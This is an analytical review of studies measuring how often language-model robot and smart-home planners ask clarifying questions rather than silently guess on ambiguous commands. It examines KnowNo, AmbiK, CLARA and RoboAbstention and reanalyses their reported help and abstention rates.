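The task success rate understates this rise. GPT-4o-mini missed the target 39.1 percentage points more often at the vaguest level than at the clearest, but its success rate fell by only 20.7 points, from 45.0% to 24.3%. Many of the runs in which it pursued the wrong object would have failed anyway, because even with every object named, it failed 47.9% of tasks after finding the right object.

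That other kind of failure dropped to 29.5% at the vaguest level because fewer runs got far enough to fail in that way. Among runs that found the right object, 52% failed with clear wording and 55% with vague wording, so vague wording did not make the model better at planning.

For most of the missed targets, one reading was better than the others. In one task, the user talks about making a baked potato and then says to "put a heated one in the sink". LLaMA3.1-8B chose a plate. In another, the user discusses a purple pillow and a lamp, and the vague version of the command uses the phrase "the lavender cushion". A person who had followed either conversation would know what to fetch, and would probably be irritated by a robot that asked.

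Jiang and colleagues also gave LLaMA3.1-8B the instructions without the preceding conversation. When the instruction was vague, including the conversation reduced the share of tasks in which the model missed the target from 81.6% to 38.8%. When the instruction already named the object, including the conversation increased that share from 17.2% to 22.6%, presumably because the conversation mentioned other things in the room.

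One of the nine levels comes closer to a forced guess. Both the instruction and the conversation are vague, and shortening the conversation removes the sentence with the only clear name. GPT-4o-mini missed the target in 53.4% of these tasks and LLaMA3.1-8B in 57.9%, only 7 and 4 percentage points more than with the complete conversation. Perhaps the planners seldom used the clear name when they had it, or the remaining hints and the list of objects in the scene were nearly as useful.

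The scoring may also be too strict in places. One user says of a pen, "I usually like blue ink, but anything will do for now", and later asks for "a writing instrument". A robot that picked up a pencil would presumably fail because the original ALFRED task calls for a pen, even though the user had said anything would do.

Jiang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how well small models follow a conversation than of how often a forced guess is wrong. Asking the user a question would have prevented many of these errors, but so would reading more carefully what the user had already said.

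### A choice made in training

The objects a robot saw in training can also fix its choice in advance. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) tested a real robot arm on three tasks: placing a cup on a tray, a bowl next to a mug, and bread on a baking tray. Average success rose from 69.6% to 97.1% when they added AmbResVLM, a vision-language model they had trained to detect ambiguous commands, ask about them and locate the right object in the camera image.

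The 69.6% is easy to misread as the success rate of a language-model planner that guesses. It belongs to a system that learned each task from five demonstrations and then looked for objects resembling the ones it had seen. Chisari and colleagues tested both systems in four conditions, with 20 attempts per task in each, and only two of the conditions offered a choice between objects of the same type. These are the averages over the three tasks:

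| Condition | Without AmbResVLM | With AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different objects | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Extra objects of the same color | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Extra objects of the same type, user wants the demonstrated one | 76.7% | 95.0% |
| Extra objects of the same type, user wants a different one | 10.0% | 96.7% |

Nearly four fifths of the overall improvement comes from the last row. If the demonstrations used a blue cup, the system without AmbResVLM kept reaching for the blue cup, and it failed all 20 times when the user wanted the yellow one. Its average success rate therefore depends on how often the experimenters asked for an object other than the demonstrated one, which they did in one of the four conditions. If a home always had several similar objects in view and people wanted the demonstrated one half the time, the same figures would give a success rate of about 43%.

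Chisari and colleagues note that without AmbResVLM, users could not control which of several similar objects the system chose, so even a request for "the yellow cup" would not have helped. AmbResVLM added both the ability to ask questions and the ability to use such descriptions, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

A separate test on photographs of an office and a kitchen suggests that AmbResVLM often asked about commands that were already clear. The model flagged 78% of the ambiguous commands, but only 48% of the commands it flagged were ambiguous. Chisari and colleagues balanced their data between ambiguous and clear commands, and if the test commands were also split evenly, the model must have flagged about 85% of the clear ones.

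## How often planners ask when the scene is given as text

When researchers describe a scene to a planner in writing, two mugs on a counter appear as two list entries, such as "a ceramic mug" and "a glass mug". A poor camera image can't hide either mug from the planner, so a failure to ask comes from the language model or from the rule that decides when to ask. Reported help rates in these tests range from 0% to 100%, and one method had a rate of 0% on one set of tasks and 99% on another. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers set thresholds and counted questions.

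### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Ren and colleagues call their method KnowNo, after the phrase "know when you don't know". It turns the choice of the robot's next step into a multiple-choice question:

1. The language model reads the scene, the command and a few examples, and writes four different next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
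2. A second prompt asks the model for the letter of the correct option. The program reads off the probability of each letter and uses it as that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

A language model usually gives a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, so scoring whole sentences would favor brief instructions. Scoring single letters avoids this because they are all the same length.

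The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets it using labelled examples. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios in which they knew what the person meant. For scenario *i*, write *f*ᵢ for the score that the model gave the right option, and κᵢ = 1 − *f*ᵢ for how far that score fell short of certainty. If the right option may be missing from the final list in at most a share ε of cases, the method takes

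*q̂* = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of κ₁, κ₂, … κ_N

where *N* is the number of examples and the brackets mean rounding up. The program then keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q̂*.

With 400 examples and ε at 15%, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st smallest shortfall is 0.79, the threshold is 0.21, meaning the right option scored at least 0.21 in at least 341 of the 400 examples. Ren and colleagues calibrate with a slightly smaller ε than their target, so that there is only a 1% chance of drawing a set of examples that breaks the guarantee.

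Suppose a user asks a robot running KnowNo to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the threshold is 0.21. If one bowl scores 0.44 and the other 0.41, both options pass and the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.07, only the first passes, and the robot takes that bowl without mentioning the other. If all five options score 0.20, none passes, and the robot also asks.

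A score of 0.90 reflects the model's own leaning, which may differ from how often people mean that bowl. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the command was "Put the soda in the drawer". There were two drawers, so the command had four readings. Only putting the Coke in the top drawer passed the threshold, so the robot did that without asking. The user happened to mean that, so the guess counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the guess to the language model's bias toward top drawers.

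### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the right option will be on the final list in at least 1 − ε of new scenarios. If the person always picks the right option when asked, the robot ends up with the right plan at least that often. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, because poor scores lower the threshold and the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

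The guarantee also holds only if new commands come from the same mix as the calibration examples, the written scene describes the objects correctly, the person answers truthfully, and the robot can carry out the plan. In the office kitchen, the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half, and Ren and colleagues imagine a household user supplying such labels while the robot is new. If the household's habits later changed, the guarantee would no longer hold for the old threshold.

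For silent guessing, the main limitation of KnowNo's guarantee is that it is an average over all commands. If 70% of commands are clear and the robot gets them all right, it could guess silently on the other 30%, get half of those wrong, and still reach 85% success. KnowNo limits how often the robot follows a wrong plan, so a silent guess that happens to be right doesn't count against that limit.

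### KnowNo's own help rates

Ren and colleagues report help rates for several kinds of vagueness, all using the language model PaLM-2L and a target success rate of 85%. The first three rows below come from a simulated table with colored blocks and bowls, and the last comes from a two-armed robot.

| What the command leaves vague | Asked | Acted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Name or color of an object, such as "receptacle" | 18% | 82% |
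| Number of objects, such as "a few" | 79% | 21% |
| Position, such as "next to" | 69% | 31% |
| Which arm to use | 92% | 8% |

The 82% in the first row is mostly harmless, because an odd name for a bowl often still fits only one sensible plan. In the position test, every command could have meant at least two places, so KnowNo was guessing in the 31% of cases where it chose a place without asking. It could still meet the 85% target if about half of those guesses were right and the robot made few other mistakes.

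A planner can also ask for help more often because it ranks the options badly, even when the commands are no vaguer. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of letters, the help rate rose from 18% to 32% for odd names, from 69% to 82% for positions and from 79% to 100% for numbers. In the kitchen tasks, replacing PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 raised the help rate from 67% to 86%, while the share of right plans stayed at 87%.

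Many of the questions in the kitchen were probably unnecessary. Ren and colleagues drew the commands evenly from seven types, and only one type had commands like "Put the Coke in the drawer", where the robot has to know which drawer the user means. Some of the other commands were clear, and some had several acceptable answers, as when a user asks for a cola and would accept either Coke or Pepsi. If the 67% help rate came from an even mix, at least three quarters of the questions were about the other six types. A few of those commands also needed a question, but common sense would have settled many of them.

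### AmbiK's paired kitchen tasks

AmbiK, the kitchen dataset by Ivanova and colleagues, contains 1,000 pairs of clear and vague tasks that differ by as few words as possible. In one pair, the clear version is "Fill the glass food storage container with honey" and the vague version omits "glass", even though the scene also contains a plastic container.

To make the pairs, the researchers wrote a list of more than 750 kitchen items and foods and sampled each task's scene from it. One language model wrote the clear task and another rewrote it to be vague. Three members of the team checked the results and agreed on more than 95% of them. The average scene contains about 23 objects, compared with three or four in KnowNo's tasks.

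The vague tasks fall into three types, according to what a planner would need to know:

- **Preferences (42%).** Only the user can settle the matter, as with the two food containers. The planner should always ask.
- **Common sense (42.5%).** Most people would know what to do. If someone asks for two eggs in the blender and the kitchen has chicken eggs and goose eggs, they mean chicken eggs.
- **Safety (15.5%).** Knowledge of kitchen safety settles the matter, such as which plate can go in a microwave. Ivanova and colleagues want few questions here, though they consider an unnecessary question about safety less of a nuisance.

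Annotators separated the types by imagining that a stranger had given them the instruction, and classed the task as a matter of preference if they would have had to ask. They were also told to favor safety tasks, because those were the hardest to collect, so the percentages don't show how common each type is in real kitchens.

The study compared KnowNo with four other methods. LAP works much like KnowNo but adjusts each option's score for whether the objects it mentions are in the scene and whether the language model judges the action possible and safe. LofreeCP also uses conformal prediction but doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. It asks the model for an answer several times and bases its scores on how often each answer appears, how similar the answers are and how widely they vary. Another method has the model propose one action and then label it "certain" or "uncertain".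 The last, No Help, never asks for help.

Ivanova and colleagues ran these methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 100 tasks to set the thresholds, with a target of 80% success, and 800 for testing. Each cell in the table below gives the help rate on preference tasks, where the planner should always ask, followed by the help rate on clear tasks, where it should never ask.

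| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 56% / 58% | 50% / 52% |
| LAP | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 8% / 8% |
| LofreeCP | 24% / 34% | 18% / 22% | 99% / 100% | 77% / 75% |
| Certain or uncertain | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

If the results are taken at face value, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never asked under three of the four methods that allowed it. Under the fourth, LofreeCP, both asked less often about preferences than about clear tasks. The Llama models asked more often, but at almost the same rate for clear and vague tasks. The largest difference in the right direction was for Llama-3-8B with LofreeCP, which asked about vague tasks two percentage points more often than about clear ones.

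Ivanova and colleagues conclude that planners tend to either always ask or never ask, and that GPT models are overconfident, scoring one option so far above the rest that only that option remains. If so, KnowNo with GPT-4 would have guessed silently on every preference task, which is hard to believe given other figures in the same paper.

### Empty lists counted as not asking

In Ren and colleagues' original design, KnowNo's robot asks for help unless exactly one option passes the threshold. AmbiK's help rate counts a question only when more than one option passes, so when none does, the robot would ask but AmbiK counts it as not asking.

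Ivanova and colleagues print the surviving options for three pairs of tasks run with GPT-3.5, one pair of each type. KnowNo's list was empty for all three vague tasks and contained exactly one option for all three clear tasks. Under the original rule, KnowNo would have asked about every vague task and none of the clear ones. Ivanova and colleagues chose these pairs at random and warn against treating them as a measure of performance, but the pairs show how much the counting rule matters.

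The thresholds suggest that empty lists were common. The paper lists a "CP value" for each model but does not define it exactly. The values match the help rates if they are the minimum score an option needs to pass. The scores of the four options in each task add up to 1, so at most one option can pass a threshold above 0.5.

| Model choosing between the options | Threshold | Most options that can pass | Help rate on preference tasks |
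|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| Flan-T5, with options from Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 1 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.26 | 3 | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.17 | 4 | 50% |

Every threshold above 0.5 goes with a help rate of zero, and both thresholds below 0.5 go with a rate of at least 50%. The opposite interpretation, in which the value is *q̂* and the minimum score is 1 minus that value, doesn't fit these results, because GPT-4 would then keep nearly every option and ask almost every time. If the value is instead the minimum score, as seems more plausible, the GPT models were certain to have a help rate of 0% before the test began, because an option was kept only if its score rounded to 1.00, and two options can't both do that.

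AmbiK measures intent coverage, the share of keywords from the user's intended action, such as "glass", that appear in the surviving options. An empty list scores zero, so the measure gives a rough idea of how many lists were empty. With GPT-4, KnowNo covered 9% of the keywords on clear tasks and 2% on preference tasks. The certain-or-uncertain method, which proposes only one action, covered 69% and 33% with the same model. If KnowNo's lists had usually held one option, as the overconfidence explanation requires, the two methods' figures should have been much closer.

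Assuming that whenever an option survived KnowNo's threshold, it was as good as the single action from the certain-or-uncertain method, dividing KnowNo's coverage by that method's coverage gives the share of lists that weren't empty. The original KnowNo would have asked in the remaining cases.

| Model | Preference tasks: reported help rate | Preference tasks: estimate under KnowNo's own rule | Clear tasks: estimate under KnowNo's own rule |
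|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 82% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% | 87% |

These estimates could be well off, since the two methods generate their options differently. They suggest that with the original rule, the planner would have asked most of the time rather than never, including about many clear tasks. The paper doesn't report how many lists were empty, which would settle the question.

The low coverage also suggests a problem with the calibration. With a target of 80%, conformal prediction should have kept a correct option in about 80% of cases, but GPT-3.5's coverage on clear tasks was 28%. Taking the quantile from the wrong end of the list of scores could make the thresholds much too strict, and so could counting different answers as correct in calibration and in testing. Either way, these results are weak evidence of how well properly calibrated conformal prediction would work on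 AmbiK.

### Other conflicts in the AmbiK results

The zero help rates for the certain-or-uncertain method have a separate problem. The method always proposes exactly one action, so a rule that counts a question only when there are two or more options gives 0% even when the model answers "uncertain". In the paper's comparison of clear and vague versions of the same command, Llama-2-7B called only the vague one uncertain in 17% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so in 4%. Their help rates therefore can't be zero if "uncertain" leads to a question.

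Ivanova and colleagues ran the same certain-or-uncertain method on 300 of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, and it asked a question on 99% of them. They count 170 of the tasks as ambiguous, a broader count than one based only on preferences. Even by that count, the method must have labeled at least 127 of the 130 other tasks "uncertain", so it flagged nearly every task, whether ambiguous or not.

With GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked for help on 85% of its own tasks but on 0% of AmbiK's. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the poorer results on AmbiK to longer and more varied tasks, which may be part of the explanation. But according to a footnote, they used the original KnowNo procedure for KnowNo's tasks. If that included the original rule for asking, an empty list counted as a question on KnowNo's tasks and as silence on AmbiK's. The 85% also isn't evidence of good judgment about when to ask, because only 170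 of KnowNo's 300 tasks were ambiguous, so the planner must have asked about at least 65% of the rest.

The paired comparison should be the best evidence in the study, because it checks whether the list of surviving options is longer for the vague version of a task than for the clear one. The text reports that no method except LofreeCP reached even 10% on this measure. The table of results has higher figures:

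| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 27% | 16% | 29% | 40% |
| LAP | 18% | 15% | 0% | 40% |
| LofreeCP | 28% | 20% | 3% | 44% |

Several of these figures also conflict with the help rates. By the paper's definition, a pair counts only if the clear version has at least one surviving option and the vague version has more. The vague version must then have at least two, and AmbiK records a question whenever two or more options survive. KnowNo's 27% with GPT-3.5 therefore implies questions on at least 27% of the vague tasks, but the reported rate is 0% for all three types. Perhaps the program didn't apply the condition on the clear version and counted pairs where the number of surviving options rose from zero to one.

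Even if figures of this size were correct, they would be weak evidence that a planner can detect vagueness. The measure doesn't penalize a planner when the clear version of a pair has the longer list, so a program that chose between one option and two by tossing a coin for each task would score 25%. Llama-3-8B scored 40% with KnowNo, but it asked for help slightly more often on clear tasks than on vague ones.

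According to the paper's prompts, No Help and the certain-or-uncertain method get their single action in the same way, so their intent coverage should be about equal. But the paper reports 0% for No Help with every model, even on clear tasks, and up to 87% for the other method. The zeros probably come from the scoring, and the conclusion that relying on a model's first choice performs worst of all depends on them.

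The LofreeCP figures are more informative because they aren't fixed at zero, but they too may hide empty option lists. They also count some useless questions as requests for help. In the tea kettle sample, the clear command was to boil water and make black tea, but the user would have to choose between LofreeCP's surviving options, which were to pick up the green tea bags, an energy bar or the sea salt.

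AmbiK's pairs are still a good basis for a test, and later work has reused them. Its most reliable result is that LofreeCP and the Llama models asked about preference tasks hardly more often than about clear ones. The zeros for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't show that those models silently guessed every time.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) relies on a language model giving inconsistent answers to a vague command. It gives the model the same command 15 times, each time with a different selection of examples and with the objects in the scene listed in a different order. If the command is "pick a block", the model might choose yellow, red and blue on three tries, but its answers should stay the same if the command names the red block.

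The program converts the chosen objects into points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, then measures the average distance between these points. A command counts as uncertain if this distance exceeds a threshold, which Park and colleagues set at the 80th percentile of distances for clear commands. About one clear command in five should therefore trigger a false alarm. For an uncertain command, CLARA then uses the model to check whether the robot could do the task. If it could, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and writes a question; otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

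Park and colleagues tested CLARA, their method for classifying commands, on about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. Roughly a third were clear, a third ambiguous and a third infeasible. CLARA classified 71.0% correctly with InstructGPT, 55.6% with GPT-3.5 and 44.7% with a small LLaMA model. These figures combine all three classes, so they don't show how often CLARA silently guessed the meaning of an ambiguous command.

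In a smaller test on a simulated table, Park and colleagues reported how often the system asked about each kind of command. The test had 108 setups with clear commands and 60 with ambiguous ones, and the system could ask once. They compared CLARA with two simpler approaches. One, based on *Inner Monologue*, gave the model examples of when to ask. The other, based on the CLAM method, asked the model directly whether the command was clear, ambiguous or infeasible.

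| Model and approach | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, CLARA | 72% | 27% |
| InstructGPT, examples of asking | 88% | 88% |
| InstructGPT, direct question | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, CLARA | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, examples of asking | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, direct question | 81% | 81% |
| LLaMA 30B, CLARA | 35% | 39% |
| LLaMA 30B, examples of asking | 7% | 5% |
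| LLaMA 30B, direct question | 93% | 98% |

InstructGPT with CLARA best separated ambiguous commands from clear ones, but still acted without asking on 28% of the ambiguous ones. In five of the nine rows, the rates for ambiguous and clear commands differ by no more than five points, so the system hardly distinguished between them. InstructGPT with examples of asking, for instance, asked about 88% of each kind.

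Some of the ambiguous commands on the simulated table were easier to recognize as ambiguous than "put the cup away". Two of the four templates told the robot to use the block or bowl "that the user wants", which makes it clear that a detail is missing. In the larger set of commands, some of the ambiguous ones may not need a question. One was "Cook something delicious for me". CLARA's uncertainty was 1.22, just below the threshold of 1.24, so the cooking robot went ahead with bacon and bread without asking. Park and colleagues count this as a failure, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that such a command has many good outcomes and doesn't necessarily call for a conversation.

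Supervised training was more accurate, but only for types of robot seen in training. A BERT classifier, a small language model trained on 1,000 of the labelled commands, sorted 92.6% of the rest correctly. When Park and colleagues trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, its average accuracy fell to 33.3%, about the same as chance. It had probably learned which phrases went with which label for a particular robot.

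CLARA also shows that a planner can ask a question and still guess silently in the same task. In one test with a real robot, the command was "Give someone something to drink", and there were two people and two drinks to choose from. The system asked which person should receive the drink but not which drink to bring. A study that records only whether the robot asked would count this as a success.

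### Smart-home agents in 2026

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. *SMH-Bench* (June 2026) tested 13 much newer models on requests to a simulated smart home. Its agents have no robot body and control lights, heating, curtains and appliances through software, but they face a similar choice between acting and asking.

The benchmark includes 150 ambiguous requests. Fifty are complaints, such as "The room is too dark", and 50 describe a situation, such as "I am going to rest for a while". The other 50 leave out a necessary detail, such as the heating time in "Use the oven to heat up my lunch". In one setting, the model received a summary of the whole home and had to respond at once. In the other, it started with basic lists of rooms and devices and could look up their current state before responding.

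| Model | Success with a summary | Success when able to look things up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% |

All 13 models except MiniMax-M2.7 did better when they could look things up. This makes sense for complaints about light or temperature, because the state of the room may show what to change, but the state of an oven can't show how long someone wants to heat their lunch.

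These are success rates, and a model could succeed by either asking or acting sensibly. When someone says the room is too dark, turning up the lights is reasonable and easily reversed. Gemini-3.1-Pro's 92% success rate therefore doesn't mean it asked about 92% of the requests, and the other 8% weren't all silent guesses. GPT-5 judged whether questions and other written replies were appropriate. Its verdicts matched human experts' in 98% of 200 sampled cases, which weren't limited to ambiguous requests.

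An analysis of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures across the whole benchmark comes closer to addressing silent guessing. Badly structured output was the most common problem, both when the model had to respond at once and when it could look things up. In the first setting, the model also made many errors in choosing between acting and asking, which *SMH-Bench* attributes to a tendency to act directly on insufficient information. In the second, excessive tool use was a more prominent problem, which the analysis links to redundant lookups on ambiguous requests.

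## How often planners ask when they see the scene

A planner that works from a camera image has to notice that there are two cups before it can ask which one the user means. The most detailed evidence on such planners comes from RoboAbstention, a benchmark Yeke and colleagues published in May 2026. On average, the six models in its main test refrained from acting 2.6% of the time when a phrase such as "the bowl" fitted several objects in the picture, and 41.3% of the time when the object was missing.

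### How RoboAbstention generates its commands

Yeke and colleagues took 250 photographs from each of five robotics datasets, 1,250 in all, and tried not to let kitchens or any other setting dominate. They generated the commands in three stages:

1. A vision-language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fills in a form describing the photograph. It lists each visible object with its color, material, shape, texture, size, state and location, and adds a few everyday objects that are clearly absent.
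2. A program with fixed rules searches the form for problems. If the form lists two red bowls, the program notes that "bowl" is ambiguous and that the bowls share a color.
3. The program fills in one of 171 sentence templates, so that "pick up the [color] [object]" becomes "pick up the red bowl".

For each photograph, Yeke and colleagues kept one command from each applicable category. The commands come from templates, not a language model, so anyone can trace why each one counts as ambiguous. But the wording is repetitive, with only 27 templates for ambiguous referents.

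The planners received a photograph and a command and answered in free text. GPT-5.4 Mini then labelled each answer "act" or "abstain". To check these labels, Yeke and colleagues compared 200 of them with human labels, and 195 matched. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 Mini found 51 of the 53 abstentions and mistook 3 of the 147 actions for abstentions. When it labelled 50 answers ten times each, it gave the same label every time for 48 of them.

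The judge overlooked 2 of 53 abstentions, so it can't have missed many questions. The opposite error matters more here, because labelling 2% of actions as abstentions could produce most of a 2.6% abstention rate. But the judge labelled all 420 of GPT-5.4's answers about ambiguous referents as actions, so it probably makes that error less often on these commands.

### Abstention by category and model

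The correct response to every command in the benchmark is to withhold action. This table shows how often the six models did so on average.

| Category | Example | Commands | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
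| Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Unclear "that" or "there" | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| State already holds | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off | 957 | 11.6% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" | 420 | 2.6% |

The models abstained least often on commands with ambiguous referents, even less often than when asked to fit a keyboard into a cup. Across the three underspecified categories (preferences, unclear pointing words and ambiguous referents), they abstained on 11.6% of commands.

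| Model | Ambiguous referent | Unclear "that" or "there" | Personal preference | All 6,069 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 30.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 1.9% | 2.6% | 60.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 9.2% |

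The overall score is a poor guide to how a model handles vague commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by a wide margin overall, mostly because it is good at noticing missing objects and abilities. But on the three underspecified categories combined, it abstained on 18.7% of commands, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 19.9%.

The wording of a command strongly affects how often Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, Google's model for planning robot tasks, abstains. It abstained on 60.3% of preference commands but only 1.9% of commands with an ambiguous referent, although both kinds come from photographs containing several objects of the same type. The word "favorite" in "hand me my favorite mug" signals that information is missing, whereas "hand me the mug" is ambiguous only if the scene contains more than one mug. In the 2023 tabletop tests by Park and colleagues, commands about the block "that the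 user wants" contained a similar cue. A planner could do well on such commands by reacting to certain words, without comparing the command with the scene.

The figures for "that" and "there" are harder to apply to a home, where the user would usually be pointing at something or have just mentioned it. The rules for this category also don't seem to require more than one movable object. If a photograph shows a single cup on an otherwise bare table, "that" is clear enough, although "there" is still unclear.

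Abstentions include more than questions, so all these figures are upper limits on asking. Similarly, the 97.4% of ambiguous referents on which the models acted is an upper limit on silent guessing. The judge's instructions give "I will grasp the nearest bowl and move it to the tray" as an example of acting. If the robot spoke that sentence before moving, the user would at least know which bowl it had picked. Yeke and colleagues did not count how many answers identified the chosen object in this way, or how many mentioned that there had been a choice.

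### How GPT-5.4 filled the gaps

GPT-5.4 acted on 5,289 of the 6,069 commands. To find out why, Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe what went wrong in each answer and sort the descriptions into groups, adding a new group whenever none of the existing ones fitted. These are the groups closest to guessing the meaning of a command:

| Group | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary target | 964 | Moves the wooden block on the right, though the command did not specify a block |
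| Overconfident identification | 702 | Names one object in the scene and handles it as if its identity were certain |
| Preference treated as a visible fact | 110 | Picks the "ugliest" mug as if ugliness could be measured |
| Lookalike | 90 | Hands over a toy apple when it cannot identify a real one |
| Invented destination | 75 | Chooses a spot on the table for "there" and puts the tool on it |

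Arbitrary choice was the largest group in the analysis, with 964 answers. The benchmark has only 420 ambiguous referents, so at least 544 of those answers must come from other categories, most likely from commands with an unclear "that" or "there".

Overconfident identification covers a wider range of mistakes. GPT-5.4 might have picked one of two real candidates, or mistaken some other object for the one in the command. A third large group contains 430 answers in which GPT-5.4 made up an object, such as a red card beside a box. These are errors about what is in the scene, so asking "which one?" would not be the right response.

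The group sizes are approximate. A language model wrote the descriptions and the group names, and several groups overlap. For example, "overconfident targeting", with 93 answers, is hard to tell apart from overconfident identification. Yeke and colleagues report human checks for the act-or-abstain labels but not for these groups. Still, the analysis agrees with the category rates and with the summary on their project page that models usually pick a plausible target instead of asking.

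### Whether the prompt allowed a question

The standard prompt doesn't mention questions, and its list of the robot's abilities omits speaking to the user. The instruction to "respond with what you would do to complete the task" also suggests that the task should be completed, so a model could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request for a plan.

This probably lowered every rate in the benchmark. When Yeke and colleagues explicitly told two planners that they could abstain, overall abstention rose to about 90%, so the 2.6% reflects what models do without encouragement rather than what they can do. Many household systems might use a prompt like the standard one, since a developer who wants a robot to finish chores has little reason to mention declining them.

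Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained in 75.2% of cases with a missing object and 6.0% of cases with an ambiguous referent. The prompt was the same for all categories, so it can't explain the gap between them. The grading may explain part of it. If the mug is missing, a planner that proposes only to scan the room gets credit for abstaining. If two mugs are in plain view, there is nothing left to search for, so the planner gets credit only if it asks or refuses.

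### Two bowls that look the same

A robot does nothing wrong by picking up either of two identical clean bowls. Yeke and colleagues define an ambiguous referent as one with several *distinguishable* candidates, but in their sample command, "pick up the red bowl" in a scene with two red bowls, the bowls could be identical.

The number of commands in each category gives a rough idea of how often matching objects have no recorded difference. To make a preference command, the program needs objects of the same type that differ in at least one visible attribute, because people have no reason to prefer one of several identical mugs. It found suitable objects in 242 photographs, compared with 420 for ambiguous referents. In the other 178 photographs (42% of the 420), the matching objects probably had no recorded difference. More than half of these, 102, come from one dataset, RoboVQA.

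Some of the 178 commands may still have needed a clarifying question. The form has no entry for who owns a mug or whether someone has drunk from it, and either could matter to the user. For many other commands, a person would presumably have picked up the nearer bowl without asking.

The planners would still rarely abstain if these commands were removed. If all 178 were harmless and every abstention on an ambiguous referent came from the remaining 242, the average rate would rise from 2.6% to 4.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 6.0% to 10.3%. GPT-5.4's would stay at zero.

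### Mistakes in the scene descriptions

The labels depend on the accuracy of the forms that Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in, as Yeke and colleagues acknowledge. If Claude overlooked a second bowl, the program would not have generated an ambiguous command, and the benchmark would only have lost an item. The damaging mistakes are those that make a clear command look ambiguous. If Claude listed two red bowls but one was really a plate, "the red bowl" was clear, and a planner that correctly picked it up was marked wrong.

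Yeke and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it is possible to work out how often it would have to happen to change the conclusion. If a share *e* of the ambiguous-referent commands were really clear, and the planners correctly acted on all of those, the abstention rate on the truly ambiguous ones would be

2.6% ÷ (1 − *e*)

If 20% of the labels were wrong, the rate of asking would be 3.2%, and if half were wrong, it would still be only 5.2%. About 94% of the labels would have to be wrong for the rate to match the 41.3% for missing objects.

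Claude Sonnet 4.6 both produced labels for the test and took it. This could give it an advantage, because a model that misreads a photograph the same way twice would agree with its own labels. No such advantage is apparent for ambiguous referents, where it abstained on 10 of 420 commands.

The planners may also have missed the second object, which would be an error of vision rather than judgment. Tests that describe the scene in writing rule out such errors. GPT-5.4's answer about "the block on the right" suggests that the model had seen another block at least some of the time, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention the side.

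RoboAbstention has no human score for comparison. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a related task, in which a robot answers questions about a home instead of acting in it. People withheld an answer in 91.17% of the cases that called for it, and the best model did so in 42.79%. These cases cover several kinds of missing information, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.6%, but they suggest that people can usually recognize when a scene doesn't contain enough information to answer.

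### Tests that include clear commands

Every command in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a planner that refused every command would score 100%. A test of whether a planner asks at the right moments needs both clear and ambiguous commands.

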